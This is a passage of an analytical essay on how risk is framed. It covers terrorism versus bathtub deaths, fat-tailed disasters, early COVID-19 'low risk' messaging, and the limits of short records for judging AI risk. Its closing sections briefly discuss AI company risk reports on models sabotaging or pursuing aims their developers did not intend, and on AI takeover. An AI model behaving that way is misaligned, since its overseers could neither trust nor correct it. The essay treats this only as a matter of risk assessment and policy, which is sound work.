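| Period | US terrorism deaths per year | Yearly risk per person | Terrorism deaths per 100 bathtub drownings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2,982 | 1 in 101,000 | 692 |
| 1970–2016 | 74 | 1 in 4 million | 17 |
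| 2002–2016 | 8 | 1 in 39 million | 2 |

Of the 3,463 terrorism deaths between 1970 and 2016, 86% happened in 2001. A count that starts the day after the worst attack on record therefore leaves out most of them. Counting only 2001 would be just as misleading, because it would overstate the risk.

Over the longer period, however, people who used the comparison could have included 9/11 and still been right about the count. An attack of that size kills about as many Americans as drown in bathtubs in seven years, so terrorists would have to carry one out every seven years to match bathtub deaths.

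As with hang-gliding, the risk of drowning in a bathtub is uneven across the population. About half of the people who drown in bathtubs are infants, so the national average of 1 in 725,000 overstates the risk for most adults.

### What a fat tail does to an average

Terrorism, like epidemics, is fat-tailed, so a short record is a poor guide to its average toll. Suppose a disaster that kills 5,000 people has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year. It kills 100 people a year on average, but a ten-year record has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of showing no deaths from it.

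Someone who estimated the risk from ten years of records would therefore usually get zero. About 17% of ten-year records would contain one disaster and give an average of 500 deaths a year. A few would contain two or more and give at least 1,000. None would give the correct answer of 100. Even fifty years of records would have a 36% chance of containing no disaster.

By contrast, if bathtub drownings are independent and average 431 a year, the yearly total will usually be within about 21 of that average, so a single year's count is a good estimate of it.

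Justin Fox, a columnist for Bloomberg, made this objection in 2017, crediting Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about rare, extreme events. Fox argued that even fifty years of data might not be enough to predict next year's terrorism. Before 2006, US house prices had gone more than fifty years without a national decline, and the belief that they could not fall helped make the crash worse. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk researcher whom Fox interviewed, agreed that looking only at the average is the wrong way to analyse the risk. In Fenton and Neil's version of Taleb's argument, terrorists could kill a thousand people in New York City next year, but lawnmowers could not.

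Critics also objected that bathtubs are useful and terrorists are not, so people have a reason to put up with the risk from bathtubs. Janan Ganesh of the Financial Times, who wrote about the "bathtub fallacy", argued that bathroom deaths could rise fiftyfold without threatening civil order, but terrorism deaths could not. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, complained that the comparison ends cost-benefit analysis too early, because people who have accepted that lightning is a thousand times deadlier see no point in asking what a security measure would cost or prevent.

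### How surprising was 9/11?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tried to estimate the probability of rare, very deadly attacks instead of arguing from averages. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, removed 9/11, and fitted curves to the death tolls of the larger attacks that remained. The deadliest of these had killed about 500 people.

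A power law was one of the curves that fitted well. Under a power law, attacks become rarer by the same factor with each tenfold rise in the death toll. With the exponent that Clauset and Woodard found, 2.4, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. Each deadly attack then has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the toll in New York on 9/11. Over the forty years, which had 13,274 deadly attacks, that gives an average of 0.36 such events, or about a 30% chance of at least one. Other versions of the model gave between 11% and 35%. Clauset and Woodard concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier in size, although it killed almost six times as many people as the next largest attack.

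The method treats terrorism as a single worldwide process that doesn't change over time. Paddock's (2013) *Editorial*, which introduced the work and responses from other statisticians, notes that some of them questioned whether attacks are independent and follow one distribution. Clauset and Woodard accept that the assumption can't hold over very long periods. They forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021 if attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, and 4–12% if the number fell to 400. The decade passed without one. That was the more likely outcome under both forecasts, so it is weak evidence against them.

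The estimates support the critics' method better than their conclusion. At the power law's historical rate, an attack at least as deadly as 9/11 would happen somewhere in the world about once in 110 years. Such attacks would kill about 9,600 people on average, because some would be much deadlier than 9/11. That is about 86 deaths a year worldwide, a fifth of the number of Americans who drown in bathtubs each year.

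But this average is unreliable. For attacks in which the attacker and target came from different countries, Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of 1.93. A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average, so the average of the recorded death tolls tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. Real death tolls have a limit because the population is finite, but the expected number of deaths then depends heavily on that limit, and therefore on attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

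### Nuclear terrorism and the limits of a clean record

A nuclear terrorist attack could overturn the comparison. In 2004 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged one in America within a decade "more likely than not". In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorist or other means, at 20% a year. Mueller and Stewart point out that this implies a 91% chance over the eleven years to 2018, and no such explosion happened.

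This is strong evidence against Garwin's number but much weaker evidence about lower ones. Suppose a nuclear attack on an American city would kill 100,000 people.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of eleven years without one | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 100 |

The clean record is about ten times as likely if the chance of an attack is 1% a year as it is if the chance is 20%, but it hardly helps to choose between 1% and 0.1%. Nuclear terrorism would kill more than twice as many Americans on average as bathtubs do at 1%, but less than a quarter as many at 0.1%. The average death tolls would be equal at about 0.43% a year, or one attack every 230 years, and the nuclear age has been too short for any record from it to show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

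Going further requires examining how an attack would work, as Mueller and Stewart do. Terrorists would have to trust corrupt foreign collaborators, obtain closely guarded material, set up a workshop with top scientists and technicians, and move a heavy, untested bomb into place without being noticed. Stealing a finished weapon would also be hard, because states fit their weapons with safety devices and often store the parts separately. These obstacles support a low estimate better than the number of years without an explosion does.

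Their answer to the general argument about fat tails is less convincing. They say tornado deaths also vary up to twentyfold from year to year, and that this does not prevent sensible analysis. But the American death toll from terrorism in 2001 was nearly 300 times the average for the other years between 1970 and 2016. Analysts can still study such a hazard, but an average from a short period is a poor starting point.

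Mueller and Stewart also dispute the claim that terrorism kills few people only because security works. Of 124 Islamist plots against the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017, attackers carried out 27 in some form and killed people in ten. The authorities stopped the other 97, most of them the work of naive amateurs. Mueller and Stewart think that if the authorities had left those plotters alone, deaths might have risen from six a year to 12 or perhaps 18. They add that shopping malls, trains and crowds remained easy targets, so better guards at airports can't explain why attacks were so rare. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary bombings and shootings, but less so for an attack like 9/11, since all of these plots took place after the authorities had tightened security.

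On Ganesh's point about civil order, polls suggest that American society was fairly resilient. Before 9/11, 88% of Americans were satisfied with their safety from physical harm, and that share rose slightly afterwards. About a quarter said in later years that the attacks had permanently changed how they lived, but cinema attendance and domestic leisure travel grew in 2001 and 2002. The larger effects on society came from government policy, including the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Mueller and Stewart argue that fear made those wars politically possible but did not make them necessary. After a bombing killed 241 American marines in Lebanon in 1983, Ronald Reagan eventually withdrew the troops and still won re-election.

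### The cost of fearing the next attack

Thinking about terrorism as a danger to the nation also led people to make bad decisions. After 9/11 many Americans stopped flying, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) cites research finding that driving twelve miles carried about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight.

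Gigerenzer estimated that 1,595 people died as a result, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. In the eight months before the attacks, Americans drove 0.9% more than a year earlier. In the three months from October 2001, the increase was 2.8%, and on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, it was 5.2%. The extra driving lasted about a year. Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month from October 2001 to September 2002 with the average for the same month in 1996–2000, after allowing for the slight rise already under way in 2001. There were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, which he multiplied by 1.06 deaths per fatal crash.

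The timing fits the explanation, but the number is uncertain. Gigerenzer notes that a study of this kind can't rule out every other cause. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* asks whether an earlier version of the estimate commits the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what individuals did from group totals. National crash figures can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Also, driving rose about two percentage points faster than usual, while fatal crashes were about 4% above normal, so either the extra trips were unusually dangerous or something else was also making the roads deadlier.

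The effect was not universal. After bombers killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but car travel and fatal accidents also fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism may explain the difference. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that passengers also avoided the Underground after the London bombings of July 2005.

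Individual risk was the right measure for an American choosing between a plane and a car. The chance that terrorists would hijack another plane somewhere mattered to the government, but a traveller needed to know the risk of each way of making the trip. A comparison like the one with bathtubs could have saved lives by informing that choice.

Psychologists call hazards that can kill many people at once dread risks, and people's fear of them depends on how the deaths happen as well as how many there are. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes two experiments that illustrate this. In one, people who had read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water offered no more money to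 remove the risk when it was ten times higher. In the other, people demanded about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its probability was 1% or 100%.

*Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that terrorists exploit this neglect of probability and can cause far more fear than the danger justifies. Governments then respond to the fear. But in his 2002 essay, Sunstein also warns that people who neglect probability may treat a real risk as if it did not exist, and adds that focusing on the worst case can be reasonable when nobody can assign a probability. So the theory does not show that every fear of a rare disaster is excessive, which would require an estimate of the probability.

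### Was the spending worth it?

Mueller and Stewart put American spending on domestic counterterrorism at about $115 billion a year, excluding military operations abroad. They estimate that the 2005 London bombings cost about $5 billion, including lost tourism and other indirect effects. The spending would have to prevent 23 attacks of that size every year to pay for itself. Their estimate for 9/11 is $250 billion, so preventing one such attack about every two years would also be enough.

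This calculation addresses Anderson's complaint, since it includes the cost of fear and disruption and takes into account what the measures achieve. Mueller and Stewart describe the bathtub comparison as only a first cut. The result is most open to doubt for attacks larger than 9/11. If a nuclear attack would cost $7.5 trillion, thirty times as much as 9/11, the spending would break even by lowering the yearly chance of such an attack by 1.5 percentage points. That would be possible if Garwin's figure of 20% had been right, but not if the chance without the spending was below 1.5%.

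Officials mostly did not make such calculations. In 2010, after nearly two years of investigation, a committee of the US National Research Council reported that it could not find adequate risk analysis to support decisions at the Department of Homeland Security. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the airport security agency for lacking a coherent way to compare the costs and effectiveness of its measures. Agencies had been able to get money just by showing that a disaster was possible and would be terrible, and few people in government asked whether a particular scanner or barrier made it less likely.

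### What does AI's short record show?

The closest AI equivalent of the bathtub comparison would be the argument that AI has killed very few people, so governments should worry about something else. The AI sceptics discussed below do not put it so bluntly.

Comparing death counts is reasonable for harms that are frequent and easy to attribute. If AI systems were directly killing thousands of users a year through obvious malfunctions, hospitals and coroners would probably have noticed. Deaths that AI only makes slightly more likely are harder to see, as the earlier example of ChatGPT and suicide showed.

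The record so far is nearly useless for estimating tail risk. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a much longer record would not settle whether AI had raised the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, as in Righetti's scenario. The probability of a decade with no such epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one, so ten years without one would leave an observer with almost no idea which rate was correct.

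AI is also changing, whereas terrorism mostly stayed the same. Mueller and Stewart support their forecast by observing that terrorists changed their methods little after 9/11 and still relied mainly on bombs and bullets. When a hazard is stable, each quiet year adds evidence about the same hazard. But a quiet year with a chatbot that could only answer questions provides little evidence about a later system that can run a laboratory or break into computers.

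Researchers also can't easily apply Clauset and Woodard's method of estimating the risk of rare disasters from smaller ones to AI. Clauset and Woodard had data on thousands of terrorist attacks, and evidence that large and small attacks followed the same pattern. It is not clear that a chatbot's bad medical advice and the loss of human control over a powerful AI system are small and large versions of the same kind of event.

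Better evidence comes from testing each step that a disaster would require, much as Mueller and Stewart examined the steps in building a bomb. The laboratory trial with novices did this. It was better evidence than a count of past epidemics, but newer models soon made it out of date, so anyone who relies on such a test has to keep repeating it.

The fear of AI catastrophe can mislead too. Someone who feels equally alarmed by a 10% and a 0.1% chance of extinction cannot judge how much a safeguard is worth. A hospital that gave up a reliable AI tool for reading scans because its managers feared superintelligence would repeat the mistake of the drivers after 9/11. Its patients would lose the benefit, and the chance of catastrophe would stay the same. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's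 existing harms worse. Marcus was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had said on television that humanity might not be here in five years.

### What do failed alarms imply?

A second argument is that past warnings of catastrophe have failed. Mueller (2026), who co-wrote the bathtub article, applied this argument to AI that September in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, which places the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade in a long line of failed predictions. After the First World War, prominent people expected the next war to destroy European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving unavoidably towards a strategic nuclear war. Similar arguments are common. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that the history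 of technology is littered with apocalyptic warnings, and according to the online essay *The Doomers Were Right*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee.

A list of failed alarms can show that confident, intelligent people sometimes predict disasters that don't happen. To show how often they are wrong, it must also include the warnings that proved justified, such as those from doctors about tobacco and from scientists about lead in petrol. Mueller and Stewart accuse Taleb of selection bias for discussing the shocks that changed history and ignoring those that did not, and a list of only false alarms has the same fault.

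Choosing the right comparison is also difficult. *The technology bucket error* (2023) objects that technologies differ too much for their good overall record to settle whether a particular one is safe. Coffee is a poor guide to AI, and nuclear weapons may be too, since they don't make decisions. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that because humanity has never gone extinct, estimates of the danger should start from zero. But no one would be alive to record a human extinction. Almost all of human history also passed without AI, so it can tell us little about what happens after people build systems more capable than themselves.

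*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) raises a more specific version of the objection, stressing that sixty years have passed without evidence of the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could build a better one, which could build a better one still. The lack of evidence counts against anyone who predicted an explosion by a date now past. But Good's claim was about what would happen once a machine surpassed human designers, and for nearly all of those sixty years no machine came close, so the lack of evidence doesn't test his claim.

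Some predicted disasters also fail to happen because people heed the warnings. Mueller quotes a New York Times editorial which holds that a society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and cites the peaceful end of the Cold War as support. This is a good reason to reject Morgenthau's claim that nothing could prevent war, but not to ignore warnings, since people are unlikely to restrain something nobody has told them is dangerous.

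Mueller's best point is that some forecasts can't be proved wrong. If humanity is still here in ten years, the people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say that they were 90% right. Survival would be only weak evidence against their forecast. Someone who began by thinking the 10% forecast and a forecast of no danger were equally likely to be correct should still give the 10% forecast about a 47% chance after humanity survives the decade. A single forecast of a 10% chance of rain is just as hard to test, so we judge weather forecasters by how often it rains across many such days.

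A long series of catastrophe forecasts could be judged in the same way. If experts had given thirty independent dangers a 10% chance each and none had happened, they would have been either very lucky or too pessimistic, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 4% of the time. That would be a serious reason to lower the next 10% forecast. Mueller's examples aren't a series of this kind, since Morgenthau and others spoke as if disaster were nearly certain. Their failed predictions count heavily against people who say that AI will definitely kill everyone, but much less against people who say that it might.

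Forecasters can make their claims easier to check by giving a probability for each year and by predicting the steps that should come before a catastrophe. Garwin's estimate of 20% a year was wrong, but it was precise enough that eleven years without the predicted event counted heavily against it.

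## Was "the risk to you is low" good advice at the start of the pandemic?

In late February 2020, "the risk to you is low" was mostly right as advice about what to do that week, but badly wrong as a guide to the next few months. On 26 February, officials knew of 15 cases of COVID-19 in the United States, not counting people the government had brought home from abroad. In a population of about 330 million, a resident's chance of being one of the 15 was 1 in 22 million. But an epidemic that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month.

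### The wording in January and February

On 27 January Nancy Messonnier, who led work on respiratory diseases at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters that the virus was not spreading in American communities and that "for that reason" the immediate risk to the general public was low (Schumaker, *New coronavirus 'not spreading' in the US, CDC says*, 2020). Roll Call's *Coronavirus transmission* (2020) quotes the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, giving the same assessment the next day.

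Alex Azar, the health secretary, used both framings at once. In MLO's *Officials say most Americans not at risk of coronavirus* (2020), he calls the virus potentially a very serious threat to public health but says that Americans "should not worry for their own safety". Officials were already acting on the public health threat. On 31 January the CDC announced its first quarantine order in over 50 years, for 195 people evacuated from Wuhan. Messonnier said the agency was preparing "as if this were the next pandemic", according to the CDC's briefing transcript (2020).

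By late February the gap between the societal and individual risk ratings had widened. In a list of key points dated 25 February, the CDC (2020) rated the potential threat to public health as high, both worldwide and in the United States, but rated the immediate risk to the general American public as low because most people were "unlikely to be exposed to this virus at this time". Azar told senators that day that the risk to "individual members of the American public" remained low, as NBC Bay Area's *Health Department* (2020) reported.

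Messonnier gave the most useful version, because it told her children accurately about their own risk and still gave the family a reason to act. In another briefing transcript from the CDC (2020), she says that the virus would spread in the country and only the timing was in question. She had told her children that she didn't think they were at risk right now, but that the family needed to prepare for significant disruption. She had also asked the local school superintendent about plans for closures.

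President Trump left out most of the warning. At a press conference on 26 February (White House, 2020), he said that the risk to Americans "remains very low" and that the 15 cases might soon be down to one or two. He added that flu killed between 25,000 and 69,000 Americans a year. Like the bathtub comparison, this set a familiar yearly toll against the first weeks of something new. Azar told the same audience that the risk could change quickly.

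### Low for how long?

Words such as "immediate" and "at this time" limited the officials' statements to perhaps a few days, and nobody gave a figure for the next three months. A listener could easily mistake a description of the present for a forecast.

Suppose that the total number of cases doubles every three days and nothing slows it. After t days there are 15 × 2^(t/3) cases.

| Day | Total cases | A resident's chance of being a case |
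|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 in 22 million |
| 15 | 480 | 1 in 690,000 |
| 30 | 15,360 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 45 | 491,520 | 1 in 670 |
| 60 | 15.7 million | 1 in 21 |

If 1% of cases are fatal, the risk of death for an average resident rises from about 0.0005 micromorts on day 0 to about 480 on day 60. So the trouble was both that officials described the risk to one person and that they described only the current risk. An individual's risk over the coming year would also have been alarming, if anyone had been able to estimate it.

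The table also shows why personal risk is a poor signal for when to act. Someone who waits until their own chance of being a case reaches 1 in 1,000 will wait 43 days, and 17 days later that chance will be 1 in 21. A government that stopped all growth on day 30 instead of day 60 would prevent 99.9% of the cases, but it would be imposing hardship on people who each had a 1-in-21,000 chance of being a case at the time.

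People tend to underestimate exponential growth, an error called exponential growth bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth did not improve their answers. In the table, cases rise by 465 in the first 15 days. Someone who expects the same rise every 15 days will predict 1,875 cases on day 60 instead of 15.7 million.

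TheMoneyIllusion's *The world is increasingly fragile* (2020), a blog post from the start of February, gives an extreme example of estimating risk from the current number of cases. The blogger assumed that one in 40 million Americans had the virus and that a young, healthy person had a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from it, then multiplied the two to get a risk of 1 in 40 billion. The calculation was a joke about people who might avoid a Chinese restaurant chain, and it was a reasonable argument for eating out that evening. But it gives only the chance that a person already has the virus and will die of it, and leaves out the chance of catching it later.

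The count of 15 was doubtful. In late February only the CDC and 12 state and local health departments could run the test, and testing focused on people who had travelled to affected areas or had been close to a known case. On 28 February the CDC (2020) announced a case with no known source. If the true number of infections on 26 February had been a hundred times higher, at 1,500, a resident's chance of being infected would still have been only 1 in 220,000, and the reassurance would still have been correct. But the forecast would have been wrong, because the epidemic would have been 20 days further along than the count implied.

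Simple doubling overestimates cases if carried too far. At the rate in the table, everyone in the country would be a case less than two weeks after day 60. On day 60, 26 April, the United States had fewer than a million confirmed cases, compared with the 15.7 million in the table. Tests missed many infections, but the spread had also slowed, partly because people had stayed at home. An early warning that leads people to act will look exaggerated afterwards.

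### Sunstein's two columns

In a Bloomberg Opinion column in late February, Sunstein applied his work on probability neglect to the virus. He wrote that nobody could yet say how large the threat was, but that many people had "an exaggerated sense of their own personal risk". He thought most people in North America and Europe did not need to worry much about catching the disease, even if they were travelling to Italy. He recommended telling people plainly how low the probability was.

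A writer at UnHerd objected that nobody can know people are exaggerating a threat if nobody knows its size. This is only partly right. Sunstein could judge the chance of catching the virus that week without knowing how large the epidemic would become. But he also predicted that, unless the disease was contained soon, it would cause more fear and economic disruption than the actual risk justified. That prediction required knowing the actual risk, which he had just said nobody knew.

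About a month later, Sunstein (2020) reached a very different conclusion in *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, which supported expensive precautions. He cited an estimate by the economists Greenstone and Nigam that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths over seven months. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based on how much money people demand to accept small risks. At that value, the benefit was $17 trillion, or over $8 trillion after adjusting for the age of the people saved. Another team studied stricter measures and found a benefit of about $5 trillion after subtracting their costs. Sunstein noted that a very slow economic recovery could eliminate that benefit.

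His method had hardly changed by March. He still wanted to compare probabilities and costs, but he now used deaths over seven months, where in February he had used the chance of infection at that moment. Spread over 330 million people, 1.7 million deaths is a risk of about 1 in 190 each, or more than 5,000 micromorts. At that level, even a purely selfish calculation favours precautions for the average person.

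### Acting before the numbers are known

On 26 January, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) called for drastic action in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, arguing that governments should restrict movement early, while they still knew little about the virus. One person can take many risks, because a life is short and the loss is limited to that person, but a society that keeps accepting a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined. If the chance is 1% each time, the chance of surviving 300 such gambles is about 5%. Norman and colleagues concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis must not be used for such dangers. They also thought that old estimates of how fast diseases spread were too low because of air travel.

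Their timing was excellent, since acting a month earlier meant acting ten doublings sooner in the table. Their reasoning is harder to accept as a general rule, because it would require restrictions for every new pathogen that might spread, including the many that die out, and it gives no way to decide when restrictions are too burdensome. COVID-19 killed millions but did not threaten to end humanity. Sunstein's figures justified strict measures without assuming a risk of ruin. The weakness of his approach was that the figures did not arrive until late March.

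Norman and colleagues also said that early estimates of the death rate were too low, because deaths lag behind cases. That same week, Messonnier pointed out that doctors report severe cases first, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is. Both effects were real, and in January nobody could tell which was larger.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave ordinary people a different reason to act. In *Preparing for Coronavirus to Strike the U.S.*, published in Scientific American in late February, she granted that the disease was mild for many people but asked them to prepare anyway, for the sake of neighbours who were old, ill or working in hospitals. She advised households to take two modest steps, getting a flu shot and buying two or three weeks of food and medicine, so that they could stay at home when necessary.

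Her argument rests on the number of hospital beds. A town might have 100 intensive care beds and 300 patients who each need one for ten days. If all 300 fall ill in the same ten days, 200 go without. If they fall ill at an even rate over a month, all of them can have a bed. A patient's chance of surviving therefore depends on how many others are ill at the same time, which people can't work out from their own age and health. Staying at home helps strangers even if it does not reduce the total number of infections.

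A low risk to each person may even help a disease spread. In *A Novel Coronavirus Emerging in China*, Munster, Koopmans and colleagues (2020) warned that a virus less dangerous than SARS, the related disease that broke out in 2003, could spread much more widely if it passed easily between people. SARS killed about a tenth of the people known to have caught it, but fewer than a thousand in all. As Tufekci noted, its victims had high fevers, so doctors could find and isolate them. But people with mild COVID-19 might not know they had it, and could go on infecting others.

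### "Don't get it" or "don't spread it"?

If most people face little danger themselves, a health campaign might do better to appeal to their concern for others. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021) tested this in *Don't get it or don't spread it* with three messages. One called the virus a serious threat "to you", one called it a threat "to your community", and one mentioned both.

| Date in 2020 | What the researchers measured | Personal | Public | Both |
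|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 March | Intention to take precautions, 0–100 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| 17–30 April | Rise in intention after reading, in points | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 21–23 December | Readers who clicked a link to a contact-tracing app | 6.3% | 6.6% | 7.3% |

In March, when the country had few confirmed cases, the public message did better than the personal one by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale among 1,930 participants. That difference is small but unlikely to be chance. Adding the personal threat to the public one did not help. In the first of the two March studies, people who read no message scored 76.4, and only those who read the public message scored clearly higher. The same study found no clear effect on plans to avoid specific places such as bars and gyms.

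The advantage disappeared in April, when all three messages raised intentions by about the same amount among 3,985 participants. Jordan and colleagues could not explain the change. Attitudes may have shifted as the epidemic grew, or the results may have differed because the researchers had rewritten the messages and asked about different precautions.

The December test measured what people did instead of what they said they would do. COVID Act Now, a website with 152,556 newsletter subscribers, put one of the three appeals at the top of each email. The combined appeal got about one more click per hundred readers than the personal one. But the website divided its subscribers by surname and sent each appeal on a different day with different news below it, so the appeal may not have caused the difference.

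Other results are mixed. Miyajima and Murakami (2021), in *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging*, ran a similar experiment in Japan and found no difference between the two kinds of appeal. Jordan and colleagues also describe a test of Facebook advertisements in which "protect your community" drew fewer clicks than "protect yourself", while "protect your loved ones" did as well as "protect yourself". The evidence counts against the assumption that people will only protect others if they are frightened for themselves, though it does not show that appeals to the public good are always more effective.

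In every survey that Jordan and colleagues analysed, people who saw a large threat to the public were more likely to plan precautions, and this link was stronger than the one for personal threat. This correlation may exist simply because conscientious people are more inclined to report both. The messages did not change how large a threat people perceived, either to themselves or to others, so any effect the public message had in March did not come from making people more afraid.

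### The risk to the young

The personal message called the virus a serious threat to every reader, though the participants' average age was under 40. Most healthy people of that age had a small chance of dying from the virus. Many Americans did not know this. In a July 2020 survey by the investment firm Franklin Templeton and the polling company Gallup, people thought on average that Americans aged 44 and under accounted for about 30% of COVID-19 deaths, but the true share was 2.7%.

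People often guess too high when asked to estimate a very small percentage, so part of this error may have nothing to do with the virus. But a tenfold overestimate matters when a parent decides whether a child can see friends, or a young adult decides whether to put off medical care. A single figure for the whole population is almost useless for such decisions because the danger differs so much by age. The societal framing misled people in this case, and a table of individual risk by age would have helped.

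"Don't spread it" was an honest reason for a healthy 25-year-old to be cautious, because it did not exaggerate their own danger. How much caution was worth asking for still depended on how many infections a given sacrifice would prevent.

### When "low" stays low

Health officials still use the wording, and it can be right for longer than a few weeks. In January 2025, after the first American death from H5N1 bird flu, the CDC said the risk to the general public remained low. The country had confirmed 66 human cases since the start of 2024, more than four times the 15 COVID-19 cases of late February 2020. But most of the people with H5N1 had caught it from cattle or poultry, and the CDC had found no spread from person to person. The CDC ended its emergency response that July.

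The two cases differ in how many people each patient infects. If 100 patients infect half a person each on average, and the spread continues at that rate, the outbreak produces about 100 further cases in total and then ends. If each patient infects two others, the tenth round alone brings 102,400 new cases. So 66 cases without human spread can be less worrying than 15 with it. Saying that the risk is low because the virus does not pass between people is also more useful than saying only that it is low, since the public then knows what news should change their minds. A mutation that let H5N1 spread easily between people would immediately make the old case count irrelevant.

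### Dated statements about AI

AI companies now publish statements of this kind about their models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that, as of summer 2025, there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July 2026, rates the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as low. The previous rating, from February, was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

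These claims are about tail risk to society, so they don't involve the mistake of dividing a danger by the population. But like the CDC's statements, they apply only to the time they were made. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. Messonnier had likewise called the risk low because the virus was not yet spreading, and either reason could soon stop being true.

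Model abilities are growing quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. They found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, and would have grown by about 85% between 15 July, the date of Anthropic's assessment, and 20 October, when METR published its review. A report from last summer that calls the risk "low" may therefore describe models that companies have already replaced.

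The current risk from AI may be hard to judge, as the risk from the virus was when tests were scarce. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months, and it retroactively raised a rating for chemical and biological risks. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk from AI even over a few months.

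One remedy is to choose in advance a warning sign that should appear before the danger. Anthropic has such a threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Both can be true, just as 15,360 cases on day 30 would have been an emergency for a government but a small danger to any one resident.

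However, the comparison with a virus fails in several places. An epidemic grows because each patient infects others, whether or not anybody wants it to, but a better AI model requires a company to pay for chips and choose to train it, and companies can stop. The closest thing to contagion would be AI that speeds up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but even there people decide what to build and release.

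More importantly, every additional infection is a harm, or at least a chance of one, so a thousand times as many infections will bring roughly a thousand times as many deaths if the fatality rate stays the same. An AI model's ability to complete longer tasks is not in itself a harm, and no similar rate links task length to deaths. A model that can do a week of programming may write malware or repair the software that malware attacks, and the balance depends on who uses it, what safeguards surround it and what the model tends to do. The danger could stay close to zero through many doublings of task length and then rise sharply, or safeguards could improve fast enough to keep it low.

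Growth is also uneven across kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. If a takeover required good judgement over months, rapid progress in programming would make it seem closer than it was.

For these reasons, nobody can extend METR's trend line to predict when "low" will become "high", as one can with 15 cases and a doubling time. Between summer 2025 and July 2026, the tasks that models could complete became several times longer, yet Anthropic's rating rose by only one step and METR's reviewers still thought "low" was probably correct. The rating rose less than one would expect if danger doubled with each doubling of ability, but anyone still relying on the 2025 rating would have missed the increase.

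## What did figures for personal risk leave out about nuclear power and nuclear war?

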